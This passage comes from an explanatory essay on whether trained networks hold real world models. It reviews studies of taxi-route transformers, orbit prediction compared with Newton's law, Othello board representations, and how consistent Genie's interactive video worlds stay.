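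The paper's remedy for these failures raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success under severe detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Most detour failures remained, so lost positions may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that we can't tell from a failed detour alone whether the state or the map was wrong.

The training method also matters. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that networks trained to predict several turns at once had better compression. This makes sense because two places may allow the same next turn but different turns a few blocks later. Depth may also help because tracking a position takes many successive updates, so *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 narrow layers for the taxi task instead of 12 wider ones, with almost the same number of parameters.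 The original results apply to particular networks, so they do not establish a limit on what transformers can learn.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained why the orbits are ellipses and also applied to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

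A network with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, made predictions with an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Repeating a planet's last position removes more than 99.8% of the squared error that comes from always guessing the orbit's average position. The network's predictions a hundred steps ahead are better evidence of skill, because their squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

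The researchers then looked at the network's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it falls back on when many rules fit a few examples. They trained copies of it on 100 small new tasks whose answers depended only on the planet's physical state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A network that relied on this state should give similar answers for similar states. But the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

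They also trained the network to output the strength of gravity, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program then searched for short formulas that matched the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them correct. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which does not include the distance at all. When the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar examples, the same search found Newton's law every time.

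That comparison favours the simple method, because it had access to the masses. In these simulations a planet's own mass does not affect its path, so the network could not infer that mass from the orbit. The researchers partly made up for this by including two force values from each test system in the training data.

They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without explaining what those values were. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor. This is weak evidence about what the models store, because all three could state Newton's law if asked and may have failed to recognise that it applied.

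### Othello boards in new tasks

The same study trained several kinds of network to predict Othello moves, then tested them on new tasks. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained copies of the networks on 100 examples. They checked whether different move orders that led to the same board received the same answer, and whether different boards received different answers. The transformer scored 0.70 on the first check and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board.

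The network was especially likely to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this bias to training, where the error on the next move directly rewards the network only for representing squares that affect which moves are legal now. According to the paper, the network represents the other squares because they will matter for later moves or because it reuses the same circuits.

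Other results from the same experiments give more support to the idea of a stored model. The researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. For whether black had more discs in the top or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. The pretrained weights must therefore have held information about the board that was useful for more than predicting moves, even though the network did not rely on the full board when it had few examples.

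### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of the orbit network kept it from learning about gravity. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin with its own list of numbers. These lists started out random, so those for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the lists with an R² of only about 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate when the representation of position is distorted.

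In a simplified task, Liu and colleagues measured how the error in this map depended on the number of bins, V, and the amount of training data, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the earlier positions to make the networks more robust to their own errors. When a network received 100 earlier positions as input, its hidden states encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). With only two positions, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse only roughly (about 0.9).

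Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

and gravity determines the acceleration. The network with the longer history nevertheless made better predictions. The formula shows why. If both known positions have independent errors of the same size, the first two terms alone make the error in the prediction about 2.2 times as large. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred positions averages the errors out instead.

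So the model that predicted better had states that contained the force less precisely. The ellipse is an exact rule for a planet that orbits one star undisturbed, but it would fail if a second star passed by, while Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues rely on probes, which show that the force or the ellipse is easy to read from the states but not that the network uses it to predict.

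### Worlds made of video

Interactive world models generate video that responds to a user's controls. The best known are Google DeepMind's Genie models. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) reports that Genie 2, from late 2024, lost track of places about 10 seconds after they went out of view. Its successor, Genie 3, produces 24 frames a second and stays consistent "for minutes of continuous interaction", according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*.

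Google announced Genie 4 in October 2026. It raises the maximum session length from one minute to about two, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). This limit does not measure how long a scene stays consistent. Gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) reports that longer sessions still contain visible flaws.

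The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* explains that Genie 3 computes each frame using up to a minute of earlier material, which is the model's context. A minute is 1,440 frames, or about 4 gigabytes as uncompressed 720p images. If a user paints a mark on a wall, walks away and finds it still there 30 seconds later, the context alone could have preserved it. The wall would be clean in a new session, so the mark's persistence does not show that the weights hold any information about it.

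How long a scene stays consistent therefore depends heavily on how much history the system keeps. The weights still have to hold a method for using that history, such as working out how the wall looks from another angle. But an increase in consistency from ten seconds to several minutes could come from a longer context, without any more knowledge of walls. It is even harder to draw conclusions about the weights of Genie 4's video network, because Gemini models running in the background help keep the world consistent.

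When a user opens a door for the first time, the context may contain nothing about the room behind it, so the details have to come from the weights or from chance. But an invented room, like a generated landscape, does not have to match anything real. Physics is a better test of what the model has stored because predictions about it can be right or wrong.

*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) lists realistic physics among the model's features. A realistic appearance is weak evidence of accurate physics. A ball dropped from 1.23 metres lands after half a second. If a simulated ball fell at a constant speed and landed at the same moment, it would never be more than 31 centimetres from the correct height, and every frame could look realistic. The error would be obvious in a drop four times as high, where a real ball would take twice as long to land and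 the simulated ball four times as long.

A model could produce even a correct fall by continuing a familiar curve, as with the ellipses. A stricter test would change something during the fall, such as putting a shelf in the ball's path. Genie 3 makes this possible because users can alter the world with text prompts while it runs. Researchers outside Google cannot look for gravity in Genie 4's hidden states, since only selected testers can use the model.

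### Intervention, transfer and detours

Intervention gives the most direct evidence that a network uses a state, but the result for one network does not carry over to others. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for move sequences that would make board-game models predict illegal moves. Sequences chosen to confuse the board probe were not effective at causing illegal moves. Training a model and a probe together hardly reduced illegal moves, and the probe's board matched the true position better than the model's own predictions did. The paper concludes that the board read by the probe had only a weak causal link to the moves. Researchers therefore have to check in each model whether a state that a probe can read affects the model's predictions.

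Transfer tests show whether the weights hold something useful beyond the original task. They need a comparison with an untrained network, because a large network can learn many new tasks from scratch. They also need more than one task, because results can differ between tasks. In the tests by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, Othello-GPT would seem to have learned the board thoroughly if judged only on disc counts, but to have learned nothing reusable about it if judged only on random labels.

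Detour tests need access only to a model's outputs, so they suit closed models. In an interactive world, a tester could walk to the same courtyard by two routes and check whether the same doors open, or block a street and see whether the others still connect. The visits would have to be far enough apart that the first was no longer in the context, because otherwise a good result might reflect only the system's record of the session. But if the world was invented during that session, only the context contains information about the courtyard, so a fair test of the weights has to use a real place or a physical law that the model could have learned in training.

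None of these tests measures how much a network stores. Listing the start, end and compass direction of all 9,846 links in the Manhattan map takes about 270,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest of the taxi networks could store about 180 million bits, more than 600 times as many. Its failures therefore did not come from a lack of space, and the map it needed for a perfect score on every test would have filled less than 1% of its capacity.
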